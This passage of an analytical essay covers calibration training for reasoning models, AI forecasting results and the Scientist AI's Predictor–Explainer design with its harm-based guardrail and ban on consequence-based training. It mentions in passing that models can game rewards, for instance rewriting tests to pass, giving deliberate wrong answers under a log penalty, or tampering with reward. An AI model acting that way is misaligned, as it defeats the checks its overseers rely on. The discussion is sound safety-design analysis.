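Later work disputes whether RLCR involves as little trade-off as it first seemed to. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that plain training pushed an 8-billion-parameter model's average confidence on the 2024 AIME from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The paper also proves that for an overconfident model, under certain assumptions, improving accuracy and improving calibration pull the network's weights in opposite directions. The model's more confident answers are more often right, so making right answers more likely also raises its average confidence, which is already too high.

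This is compatible with the proof for RLCR, which identifies the best answer and confidence to give but not how training reaches them. The two goals can still interfere with each other during training.

Their alternative, DCPO, splits each response into two parts and trains the first, the reasoning and the answer, only on whether the answer was correct. It trains the second, the stated confidence, only on how close that confidence came to a target. The target combines whether this answer was right with the share of the model's attempts at the same question that were right.

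Lee and Lee's method, RL-ARC, keeps the RLCR reward and has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. If the answer is right, the model loses reward for any gap between the two confidences. If the answer is wrong, it loses reward for being confident in its reasoning.

The table gives accuracy followed by calibration error. The results from Lee and Lee are for Qwen3-8B.

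| Test | Plain training | RLCR | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (Damani and colleagues) | 63.0%, 0.37 | 62.1%, 0.03 | – |
| Six other tests (Damani and colleagues) | 53.9%, 0.46 | 56.2%, 0.21 | – |
| AIME 2024 (Ma, Wen and colleagues) | 40.0%, 0.52 | 32.8%, 0.22 | DCPO: 41.6%, 0.19 |
| Average of five maths tests (Ma, Wen and colleagues) | 57.4%, 0.37 | 56.5%, 0.14 | DCPO: 60.8%, 0.13 |
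| Maths tests (Lee and Lee) | 66.6%, 0.32 | 66.0%, 0.16 | RL-ARC: 66.1%, 0.15 |
| Six other tests (Lee and Lee) | 47.2%, 0.48 | 51.0%, 0.22 | RL-ARC: 51.6%, 0.17 |

RLCR's drop from 40.0% to 32.8% on the AIME amounts to only about two problems, because the exam has just 30. Over all five maths tests, the loss was 0.9 points. The plainly trained model scored 60.4% when the researchers read its confidence from its token probabilities instead of having it state one, and RLCR's loss is larger against that score. Lee and Lee also report a bigger loss for one other model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on R1's outputs. It scored 59.5% on maths after plain training, 52.1% after RLCR and 56.7% after RL-ARC. How much accuracy a model loses when it is trained to report its confidence honestly seems to depend a good deal on the model and the method, and DCPO's results suggest that the loss can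 be close to zero.

RL-ARC's advantage on unfamiliar tests may arise because its formula no longer gives a model the highest reward for stating its true chance of being right. If both extra penalties had a weight of 1, a model with a 70% chance of being right would maximise its reward by stating about 58%. Lowering stated confidence is useful when models are overconfident, as they are on unfamiliar questions, but it would harm a model that was already calibrated.

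All these repairs used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Even after RL-ARC, Qwen3-8B's stated confidence on unfamiliar tests was off by about 17 percentage points on average, which would make it a poor basis for any decision with a strict threshold.

### What search displaced

Premise 4 is mostly wrong. On questions that more thinking could settle, single-pass models usually guessed, so reasoning mostly replaced guesses. People who switched to reasoning models chose a slow answer that was right more often over a fast one that was often wrong. Their choice is little evidence of how they would have responded to an honest "48% confident", because the fast models rarely gave one. This also weakens premise 1, which requires that people could get a fast answer with a usable statement of doubt.

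Developers didn't have to choose between making their models search and making them hedge honestly. When Damani and colleagues had the RLCR model skip its written analysis of its uncertainty, it used 113 tokens per HotpotQA answer, about 20 more than the plainly trained model's 92, and its calibration error was 0.09 instead of 0.37. This weakens a narrower claim that a defender of the inference could make, that developers could have spent computation on honest hedging but chose to spend it on search, although the way the benchmarks worked gives that claim some support.

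Calibrated confidence estimates can also improve the search. Damani and colleagues sampled many answers to each question and found that weighting each answer's vote by its stated confidence gave better results than a simple majority vote. Calibration should also help a model decide when to stop. A chemist who mistook a 70% chance of a stable compound for 99% might skip a calculation that was well worth doing.

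## Does deeper computation help where the evidence does not settle the question?

A program can check a contest answer in seconds, but no one can check today whether a drug will pass its trial next year, or whether a method for controlling AI systems will still work on the next generation of them. On many questions like these, the posterior probability is well away from 0 and 1, so the right final answer is that probability. Reasoning could still help, because a first guess can be far from the posterior. Forecasting is the best place to test this, because forecasters state probabilities that can later be compared with what happened.

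### How much error thinking can remove

Forecasting researchers mostly use the *Brier score*. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the posterior is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

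The term q(1 − q) comes from data uncertainty, and even a perfect reasoner with the same evidence could not get below it. More computing or better training can shrink only (p − q)².

For the bent coin, with its posterior of two thirds, the floor on the expected score is 0.222. A forecaster who says 80% has an expected score of 0.240, so thinking longer can lower it by at most 0.018. Suppose examining the coin would move the posterior to either 90% or 20%. The floor would then average 0.113, a drop of 0.109, which is about six times the most that thinking longer could achieve.

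### The 2026 standings

ForecastBench is a running contest that compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an earlier report on the contest, gives Brier scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. If the superforecasters' forecasts had been the best probabilities the evidence allowed, the gap of 0.020 would mean that GPT-4.5 was typically about 14 percentage points off, and no amount of thinking would have removed the other 0.081. Superforecasters make mistakes too, so the part that thinking can't remove is probably smaller. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and the institute projected that they would match superforecasters in late 2026.

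AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters a little earlier than expected. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that it could no longer statistically distinguish superforecasters from systems built by Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also became the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. In preliminary results, 17 submissions ranked above them on questions generated from databases, such as questions about share prices. However, the institute last collected superforecasts in 2024 and has extrapolated since.

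ForecastBench now publishes a Brier Index, on which 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess, according to Epoch AI. Lightning Rod, a company that builds forecasting models, reported a median of 69.3 for superforecasters and a score of 67.7 for its own Foresight-v3. The published figures fit the formula 100 × (1 − √Brier), which would make the Brier scores about 0.094 and 0.104. Both are far from a perfect score of zero, so the best human and AI forecasters remain quite unsure about many of these questions.

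The newest results come from Metaculus, a forecasting site that pits a team of its ten best bots against ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported on 1 December that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. They had won by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individual professionals still took the top four places. A team of all 274 bots did worse than the team of ten, losing by 12.08 points.

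*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot was in first place in the Metaculus Cup, which anyone can enter, and AI agents held five of the top ten spots. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) concluded in November that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. It is less clear how well they do on other types, such as conditional questions about how one event would change the chances of another.

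### How much of this is reasoning?

None of these standings isolates the effect of reasoning. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, filters the results, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to weigh their arguments. Any of those steps could explain its rank. A clean test would give one model the same articles and questions with thinking on and off, then compare Brier scores. The closest test so far is the survey experiment in *Synthetic Personalities*, where thinking made almost no difference.

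De Neufville doubted a year earlier that language models were the right tool for forecasting, but he now credits reasoning and thinks that agents work through a question much as a skilled human does. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, so he has direct experience with such agents and also an interest in their success.

Market questions are a poor test of reasoning for a separate reason. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, which is already a good forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of the forecasters on the leaderboard did worse on these questions than a program that simply copied the price would have. None reliably beat the price, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close.

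The price already reflects computation, because traders read the news and argued with each other to produce it. But for someone who can see the price, further thinking has added nothing measurable, and the customer ends up with a hedged answer. This also makes an older objection from Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) somewhat less significant. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, pointed out that superforecasters had a Brier score of about 0.039 on market questions, while the best AI had 0.059. Part of that gap may reflect how closely each of them followed the price.

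### Training on what happened

A right-or-wrong reward would teach a forecaster to guess, so researchers use rewards such as the Brier score, whose squared penalty also appears in RLCR. These rewards are noisier than those for maths. A program checking a maths answer returns the same result every time, but even a perfect 70% forecast will score badly three times in ten. A model therefore needs a great many resolved questions to learn from.

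In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to forecast events using only information from before they happened, and rewarded it once the outcomes were known. Its Brier score improved by 27% and its calibration error halved. It also beat Qwen3-235B, a model seven times its size.

Training gave the model no new evidence about the test questions, so the gain came from making better use of what it had. The model could have done this without reasoning better. Models tend to be overconfident after ordinary reasoning training, and one that only learned to lower its 95% forecasts to 75% could improve its Brier score a good deal. The halved calibration error suggests that some of the gain came from this kind of hedging.

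Turtel had worked on an earlier version, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025). As *FutureWorld* (2026) describes that approach, a 14-billion-parameter model learned from about 110,000 resolved questions and became substantially more accurate. However, it worked from a fixed prompt of information collected by others, so it could reason about that evidence at any length but could not gather more.

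Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, removed that restriction. Their model could search the web, read pages and look up financial data, with filters to block anything published after the question's cutoff date. They trained it with GRPO and a Brier reward, on a set of just over 2,100 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The model uses only 3 billion parameters at a time, yet it scored 0.254 on 265 test questions, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5 with the same tools, at about 5% of the cost. (These are "soft-Brier" scores, a variant that is not comparable with ForecastBench's numbers.)

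A difference of 0.002 on 265 questions is a tie, but tying with a far more expensive model is impressive. The trained model's lead was largest on questions where the crowd was uncertain. Looking for evidence should help more on those questions, because a market price of 97% usually already reflects the available evidence.

"Search" has a different meaning here than in premise 3. Factoring 2,491 requires no new data, whereas Afifi and colleagues' model retrieves new data, which lowers the floor in the Brier formula. A customer who is unhappy with a 60% forecast and asks the forecaster to "look into it" probably wants more evidence, for which a longer chain of thought would be a poor substitute.

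### When longer thinking makes the answer worse

Language models sometimes become less accurate when they reason for longer, whereas an ideal reasoner would at worst waste money. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), by Gema and colleagues, describes five main tasks built to find the conditions under which this happens. In one task, models had to count someone's fruits, an apple and an orange, from a prompt full of irrelevant details. Some models got more distracted by the details as they reasoned for longer. In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, some relied less on hours of study, which was a good predictor, and more on habits that only sounded relevant.

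The grades task is more worrying here because habits do not determine grades, so the right answer is an estimate. Those models began with a sensible estimate and moved away from it as they reasoned. Similarly, someone could study ten coin tosses until they saw a pattern and raised their estimate from two thirds to 80%. Without new data, that change would worsen their expected Brier score by 0.018.

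Gema and colleagues established that this failure occurs on purpose-built tasks, but their results provide little evidence of how often an ordinary user would run into it. Models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic tests however long they reasoned. Accuracy also declined little with longer reasoning on an older set of tasks where larger models had done worse than smaller ones.

All the models in that study are from 2025 or earlier, so it is an open question whether the leading models of late 2026 still make the grades mistake. Thinking still sometimes hurt one 2026 model's performance in *SyntaxBench*, but that test has certain answers, so it is weak evidence about estimates.

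### Judging research proposals

Much of safety research has neither a checker nor an outcome that arrives on a known date. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can at least judge which research is worth doing. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety studies, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers scored them alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark uses 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. Other researchers' scores agreed with that researcher's ranking an estimated 77% of the time.

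The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time. The rest scored as low as about 41%, and none was clearly better than chance. With 92 pairs, each result is uncertain by roughly 10 percentage points either way. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it, so a year of rapid progress on other tasks had not obviously improved results on this one.

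More thinking helped Fable 5, whose score rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort, and from 46% to 58% in a harder version of the test in which it saw one proposal at a time. Baig and colleagues also tried more thinking with four other models, and none of them improved in both versions.

Missing data cannot explain the whole shortfall. The human researchers read the same proposals and agreed 77% of the time, so the text contained something that the models failed to use. (The humans did have the advantage of discussion. Before it, and without the filter for confidence, their agreement on proposals written for the same prompt was only 53%.)

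Some of the models' errors came from focusing on how well each proposal answered its question, which the instructions told judges not to do. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter right on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, where guessing would get half. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs. Models also changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 points when the two proposals swapped places. A better judge could avoid both mistakes without any extra evidence.

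The labels are the researchers' opinions, which limits what these results can show. Nobody carried out the 135 studies to see which were useful. If the researchers share a prejudice, a model could get a low score for judging the studies correctly.

Models do much better when they can see the results of experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it and reported the result, and the model then designed the next one. The best human expert needed 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37). In *TASTE* the model has to judge an idea by reading it, whereas in *TasteVal* it can test an idea and drop it if the result is bad. Reasoning models are good at this kind of search.

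Studies of the social sciences and of research ideas in general have found more mixed results. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, report that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to choose better questions. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, found nearly the reverse. They compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with what researchers later published in 2026, and the models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Zhong and colleagues measured resemblance to what people did, so a good study that nobody ran would count against the model.

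Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In the first tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that on Epoch AI's own work tasks, none of six models met the institute's standard for an employee.

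The gap seems real, but it can widen even while performance improves on both sides. In about a year, AI forecasters went from clearly worse than the professionals to level with them on questions that no program can check in advance. Forecasting has a stream of outcomes, which *TASTE* lacks, so the dividing line may be whether events eventually show if an answer was right.

### When the hedge is the better product

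Extra thinking can help less than expected because the data are missing, the model searches badly, or no training signal was available to teach it. The right response to a hedged answer differs in each case.

If the data are missing, as with the bent coin, more computation can't improve on a hedged answer. Forecasting probably contains a lot of questions like that. Bots and professionals now get similar scores by rather different methods, and both are still far from perfect, as we would expect if both were approaching the lowest error the available evidence allows. They could also share the same blind spots, so this isn't proof. Even on these questions, a system that can fetch more data could improve on the hedged answer.

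Poor search is a reason to improve the search. When Fable 5 marks down the better of two proposals because the other answers the prompt more neatly, saying it is only "55% sure" would be better than false confidence. But anyone choosing what to fund would rather have a judge without the bias, and the hedge is useful only until somebody builds one.

Developers need known outcomes to teach a model to say how unsure it is, just as they do to teach it to answer well, so a missing training signal is not another point in favour of hedging. Turtel and colleagues halved their model's calibration error by training it on actual outcomes, and Damani and colleagues' RLCR reward depends on knowing whether each answer was right. Where outcomes never arrive, a developer can neither train a model to give calibrated probabilities nor check whether it does.

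A model that is well calibrated on questions with known outcomes might also be well calibrated on questions without them. The evidence so far is not encouraging, since Lee and Lee's model remained poorly calibrated on unfamiliar tests. Many safety questions have no known outcomes. Someone told that a control method has a 60% chance of working on the next generation of models should want to know how often earlier claims made at 60% proved correct, but often nobody will have kept a record.

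## Do scientist-AI designs refuse deeper computation?

Both of the main papers on the Scientist AI let the system compute for longer on a hard question, and neither proposes the kind of predictor Premise 5 is about, one that only hedges. The papers do limit how developers may train the system and what it may remember from one question to the next. Those limits could still matter a lot, because reasoning models got much of their ability from a kind of training that at first sight seems to be what the papers forbid.

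### Computing in advance

In the 2025 version, a *world model* generates theories that could explain the data and weights them by their posterior probabilities. The inference machine answers questions by averaging these theories' predictions. Computing an exact average would usually take far too long.

The design therefore relies on *amortized inference*, which means training a network once so that it can later estimate probabilities quickly, without a fresh calculation for each query. The world model generates much of the training material by simulating situations that fit its theories, which takes computing but no new data. Bengio and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, whose nine rules fit on a page of code, although playing it well takes a large network. The system needs real data mainly to discover the rules. After that, they argue, only computing limits how accurate the inference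 machine can get.

Up to this point the design resembles the one in premise 5, since nearly all the work happens before anyone asks a question. But Bengio and colleagues add that a finite network cannot immediately give its most accurate answer to every query. They compare its immediate response to Daniel Kahneman's System 1, human intuition that is fast, not always coherent and easy to manipulate. They therefore suggest a second stage of variable length, in which the machine writes explanations, arguments and proofs before it settles on a probability, and they cite OpenAI's work on chains of thought as a precedent. If an attacker's prompt exploits a weak spot in the network's first response, the system could also use the extra time to generate explanations and test cases to correct it.

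A developer who reduces the inference machine's computation may change its beliefs as well as make its answers less precise. A theory gains weight when it makes the observed data likely, and the inference machine has to estimate that likelihood. If a theory takes a lot of computation to apply, the estimate tends to come out too low and the theory loses weight. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect such a system to give more weight to the approximations of chemistry than to the equations of quantum physics for large molecules, and more to biology than to chemistry for even larger systems.

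### A direct estimate and a deliberate one

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* describes two ways for the Predictor to answer a question. It can return an estimate straight from the network ("system 1"), or it can use a second trained network, the *Explainer*, to propose relevant statements ("system 2"). In the second case, the Predictor estimates how likely those statements are, and the answer is an average over the ways they could turn out.

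For the statement that 2,491 is prime, the direct estimate might be 48%. Suppose the Explainer proposes "2,491 = 47 × 53". The Predictor now only has to check a multiplication, and it gives this statement 99%. If the statement is true, 2,491 cannot be prime. If it is false, the chance is perhaps one half. The new estimate is

0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005

or 0.5%. Had the Explainer proposed "2,491 is divisible by 7" instead, the Predictor would have rejected it and ended up at about 55%. The Explainer may have to try many candidates before one settles the matter, so this is search on the particular question in the sense of premise 3.

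The paper's own example is a proof sketch that raises confidence in a mathematical conjecture. Suppose the Predictor's direct estimate for a conjecture is 60%. The Explainer proposes two lemmas, A and B, which together would come close to proving it. The Predictor gives A 95%. It gives B 90% if A is true and 50% if A is false. For each combination, it also estimates the chance that the conjecture holds:

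| Lemma A | Lemma B | Chance of this combination | Chance of the conjecture, given this combination | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 85.5% | 99% | 84.65% |
| True | False | 9.5% | 30% | 2.85% |
| False | True | 2.5% | 30% | 0.75% |
| False | False | 2.5% | 20% | 0.50% |

The products add up to about 89%, which is the combined estimate.

Two lemmas have only four combinations, but 30 lemmas would have more than a billion, so the system uses *Monte Carlo averaging*. It draws "true" or "false" for each lemma according to the Predictor's probabilities, records the resulting probability of the conjecture, repeats this many times, and averages the results. In this example, 100 draws would typically give an estimate within about 2.5 percentage points of the full sum, and 10,000 draws within 0.25. The Explainer can also propose several different sets of lemmas and average over those.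 An operator could therefore use more computation to get a better estimate, much as a customer does by raising a reasoning model's effort setting.

A perfectly consistent predictor would gain nothing from working through lemmas, because the laws of probability require its direct estimate to equal the average, whichever lemmas one picks. The gap between 60% and 89% means that the Predictor's estimates for the lemmas and the conjecture were inconsistent. Training is supposed to remove such inconsistencies, so the direct estimate should move toward the average.

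The same law also keeps answers uncertain when they should be. For the bent coin, the Explainer might propose "this coin lands heads 80% of the time". A consistent Predictor would weight that statement and its alternatives properly and again arrive at two thirds, unlike the models whose estimates of students' grades got worse with reasoning.

The system also judges the proposed statements differently from an ordinary chain of thought. In R1's training, every token of a correct answer got the same credit, including the detours. In this design, each statement has its own probability, and a pointless one barely changes the average. Bengio and colleagues had already contrasted their plan with OpenAI's o1 and o3, saying that their system's explanations would have to be coherent, as measured by their statements' joint probability.

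However, the Explainer chooses which statements the Predictor considers, and this is a weakness. Suppose a different pair of lemmas would have produced 70%. An Explainer that always picked lemmas like the first pair could push estimates up without the Predictor misjudging any statement.

In *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues let the Explainer do the kind of thinking that reasoning models do. They call the Explainer a "generator" and the Predictor an "estimator". They argue that the generator need not meet the estimator's safety standards, because a neutral estimator evaluates whatever the generator produces. They compare the pair to an untrusted prover and a trustworthy verifier.

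The comparison works best for proofs, since a valid proof is valid whatever the prover's motives. A one-sided selection of plausible arguments, like a lawyer's, is harder to deal with, because the estimator has to notice what is missing. *Safety from Honesty* partly answers this with a training objective that penalises an argument whose stated probabilities don't support its conclusion. How well that would work depends on how consistent training makes the Predictor.

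### Caution is not enough

The 2026 paper defines *epistemic caution* as the absence of confidence that the posterior does not share. Write Q for the Predictor's estimate that y is true in context x, P for the posterior, and ρ for a tolerance between 0 and 1. The Predictor fails on a query if

Q(y | x) > 1 − ρ/2 and P(y | x) < 1 − ρ

or

Q(y | x) < ρ/2 and P(y | x) > ρ

With ρ = 0.1, the Predictor fails if it gives more than 95% probability to something whose posterior is below 90%, or less than 5% to something whose posterior is above 10%. It is epistemically cautious if, for every ρ, the share of failures among the queries it receives falls to zero as training computation grows.

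An answer of 48% for 2,491 passes this test, although the posterior is zero. A machine that answered 50% to every question would pass perfectly. But the paper requires more than caution. An accurate Predictor must also approach the posterior itself, which is 0 or 1 where the data and logic settle a question. Leaving 2,491 at 48% therefore counts as an approximation error, which more computation should reduce.

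The paper's proof that the Predictor becomes cautious is only a few lines long because it relies mainly on the assumption that, with enough training, the estimates converge to the posterior on nearly all the queries people will send. A failure requires an estimate to differ from the posterior by more than ρ/2, so failures must become rare. The result doesn't guarantee caution on any particular query, and the paper acknowledges that the Predictor may still be overconfident on unusual ones.

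Training has to stop at some point, and some error remains. Bengio and colleagues suggested handling this computational uncertainty by putting a confidence interval around each estimated probability and making a guardrail stricter when the interval is wide.

*Safety from Honesty* expresses this as a margin. If the Predictor's error is at most δ, the posterior is guaranteed to be below a threshold h only when the estimate is below h − δ. If an operator wants to allow only actions with less than a 1% probability of harm, and the error is at most 0.4 percentage points, an action estimated at 0.5% may go ahead. With an error of up to 2 points, no estimate is low enough, and the guardrail has to block everything. A strict threshold is therefore usable only with a very accurate predictor, which requires more training or more computation on each query.

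So an operator would need to know δ to decide whether to compute further, and the paper leaves quantifying it to future work. It lists a separate estimator of the Predictor's errors as one engineering direction. The Explainer could provide some clues. If one pair of lemmas leads to 89% and another to 70%, at least one of those estimates is off by 9.5 points or more. Agreement would be less informative, since both pairs could share a mistake.

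The rule for withholding an answer has a different purpose. The Predictor always returns a probability. Ordinary code around it, called the *scaffold*, decides whether to release the number, and it withholds the prediction when

logit P(harm if released) − logit P(harm if withheld) ≥ α

where logit(p) is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds, α is a threshold that the designers choose, and the Predictor itself estimates both probabilities. Say α is 0.5. If releasing an answer would raise the chance of some disaster from 0.1% to 0.2%, the difference is 0.69 and the scaffold withholds it. If the chance would go from 10% to 10.1%, the difference is only 0.01 and the answer goes out, although the added risk is the same 0.1 percentage points. The rule is sensitive to anything that multiplies a small risk.

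It responds to danger and not directly to doubt. A harmless 48% for 2,491 would pass, while completely reliable instructions for making a poison should not. (The paper does separately recommend abstaining in safety-critical uses when the approximation error is large.)

### What the design forbids

*Safety from Honesty* sets out its most important prohibition in its definition of *consequence-invariant training*, in which no training signal depends on a deployed answer's effects on the world. Developers may not reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of those effects, whether real, predicted or desired.

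A system that forecasts bank failures could cause one by publishing an 80% chance that a bank will fail, if depositors read the forecast and withdraw their money. If the developers kept whichever version had the best record of published forecasts, they could end up selecting for forecasts that cause what they predict. The paper rules out choosing between saved versions of a Predictor by their errors after deployment.

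Within a training run, the Predictor learns only from a fixed dataset, so its deployed outputs cannot feed back into it. Developers may record what happened to the bank and add it to a larger dataset for the next run. They may also train the Predictor to predict consequences, including those of its own forecasts, but they may not reward it for causing them. Fornasiere and colleagues describe questions of the form "if you were to output 80%, how likely would the bank be to fail?"

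The other major prohibition is on memory across queries. Bengio and colleagues want each call to be a fresh instance because an agent needs a lasting internal state to store its goals.

This does hinder deep computation across queries, though it doesn't limit the depth of any single answer. A Predictor could work on one conjecture for a week and then have to start again when somebody asked about a closely related one. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest how much this can hurt performance, since it did much worse when the test software discarded its hidden reasoning between moves. Users could paste earlier results into a new query, and *Safety from Honesty* lets the scaffold include a history of past queries when it assesses harm. But Bengio and colleagues point out that feeding the system's outputs and new observations back into it is how one would turn it into an agent. Having to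 start again matters mainly for the long projects on which AI companies now use so much of their computing.

The 2026 paper still allows tools such as database lookups, simulations and code execution if they reduce the error on the current query, their results enter the Predictor only as information to condition on, and using them doesn't train it to steer the world. The scaffold could run a factoring program on 2,491 and give the Predictor the result as an established fact. It could also fetch new documents and label each claim with its source before passing them on, which would help with some questions where the data are missing.

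None of these rules caps the number of statements the Explainer may propose or the number of draws in the average, and the paper gives no rule for when to stop. It also defines the direct estimate and the deliberate one without explaining how to choose between them, so a builder would need something like the value of computation to decide.

### Training reasoning toward a posterior

If developers can't use rewards for consequences, they need another way to teach a network which reasoning to produce. For this, both papers cite *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023), which treats the missing text as something to infer.

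Take a question x, an answer y, and a chain of thought z that might connect them. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible chain:

P(z | x, y) = P(z | x) × P(y | x, z) / P(y | x)

The first factor is large if the chain plausibly follows the question, and the second is large if the chain makes the answer likely. A language model can compute both for any given chain. The denominator is hard to compute because it is a sum over every possible chain. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ chains of 100 tokens.

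Hu and colleagues avoid computing the sum by using *generative flow networks*, or GFlowNets. A GFlowNet learns to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the output with the highest reward. If the reward R(z) is the numerator of the formula, outputs produced in proportion to it are samples from the posterior.

One common objective for GFlowNets, trajectory balance, makes this fairly easy to see. The network has a probability q(z) of writing chain z, and it also learns a single number Z. For each chain it tries, the loss is

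(ln Z + ln q(z) − ln R(z))²

If the loss is zero for every chain, then q(z) = R(z) / Z. The probabilities q(z) must sum to 1, so Z must equal the sum of all the rewards, which is the denominator nobody could compute directly. The network learns this sum by evaluating one chain at a time.

Suppose only three chains matter, with rewards of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. A model trained to maximize reward would write the first chain every time. The GFlowNet's loss is zero when Z = 0.10 and the three chains appear 60%, 30% and 10% of the time.

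Hu and colleagues fine-tuned language models in this way for tasks such as continuing a text or filling in a missing passage. They report that the method can be an effective alternative to both ordinary training on examples and reward maximisation. They also describe GFlowNets as reinforcement learning algorithms that seek diversity, so the Scientist AI's rules must allow some methods called reinforcement learning.

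A predictor's final probability is an average over explanations, so the proportions in which it samples them matter. Bengio and colleagues consider two equally good explanations of the data, only one of which implies that an action is harmful. Suppose that one puts the chance of harm at 80% and the other puts it at 2%. A system that samples them equally often gives 41%. A system trained to find a single best explanation gives 80% or 2%, depending on which it settled on, and might express equal confidence either way.

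A serious limitation of the method is that its loss doesn't show whether the network has missed an explanation. If the network only ever tries the first of the three chains, it can set Z = 0.06, write that chain every time, and have a loss of zero on everything it has tried, even though two other explanations exist. Bengio and colleagues compare finding every explanation to finding every mountain on Earth with only an altimeter. They propose giving the system all existing human theories as starting points, which at least prevents it from overlooking an explanation somebody has already thought of. They also note that researchers have used these methods to infer theories only in narrow domains, with networks much smaller than the leading models.

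A GFlowNet can also be made to work more like a conventional search. Raising every reward to the fifth power before training would make the first chain appear 97% of the time and the second 3%. Bengio and colleagues mention such adjustments as a way to make GFlowNets approximate the best solution to a combinatorial problem. This would suit finding the factor 47, where one good candidate is enough, but it would be a bad way to weigh two explanations of an accident.

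### Would a reward for correct answers break the rule?

Whether a Scientist AI could learn from a fixed set of checkable problems, like the one used to train R1-Zero, depends on what the check measures and which score the developer uses.

Checking whether 2,491 is prime doesn't require considering the effects of the answer, because the number has the same factors whether or not anybody publishes a prediction about it. *Safety from Honesty* allows proven statements and the outputs of executed programs into the training data as facts, so using them to correct the Predictor is just fitting it to data.

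The paper's formal test gives the same result. It imagines relabelling possible futures without changing the past or the prior probabilities, for instance by swapping the worlds where a coin lands heads tomorrow with those where it lands tails. A training process passes if such relabelling makes no difference to it. A reward for preferring one future over an equally likely one fails. The factors of 2,491 are the same in every future, so a score based on them should pass. (The paper says that the exact relationship between this test and the informal prohibition still needs study.)

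DeepSeek's reward would still conflict with another requirement, that the posterior be the unique optimum of the training objective. A right-or-wrong reward favours guessing, so a model would get the most reward on the bent coin by always saying "heads" rather than giving the posterior probability of two thirds.

A developer could keep the problems and change the score. The Predictor receives a statement and returns a probability, so a squared or logarithmic penalty on that probability would work. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the logarithmic penalty encouraged deliberate wrong answers. The Predictor cannot give such answers because it does not choose which statement it judges.

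The Explainer could learn from the same problems if it were rewarded for improving the Predictor's estimate. This seems to meet a condition that *Safety from Honesty* sets for components that learn to choose tools, which should be judged by how much they improve the score on the Predictor's training objective, not by their effect on the world.

Programming problems are much like the arithmetic if the program is tested in a sealed environment and the tests only read its output. But a program acts when it runs, and if it can earn the reward by rewriting the tests, training rewards the effects of the answer. Bengio and colleagues worry that a system might learn to tamper with its reward even when reinforcement learning takes place in a simulated world. They rely on several differences between their system and such agents, including that theirs maintains many hypotheses at once and has no lasting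 state. A fixed set of problems would therefore not be enough to make a training method acceptable.

When a forecasting model is trained as in Turtel and colleagues' work, the outcomes are ordinary data about the world as long as nobody acts on the forecasts. But if a developer published the forecasts, waited, and updated the model on how they turned out, that would recreate the loop from the bank example.

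So the rule seems to allow much of the training that made reasoning models strong in maths, as well as training on the more carefully isolated parts of programming. It excludes training the Predictor on how its own actions turn out in a live environment, which the 2026 paper says would reintroduce the selection pressure the design is meant to avoid. A separate objection is that long searches could bring goals back even without such training.

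### A predictor with only one pass

The inference from reasoning models would apply to a different design, one with the Explainer removed. This predictor would be trained toward the same posterior and obey the same prohibitions, but would always answer in a single pass.

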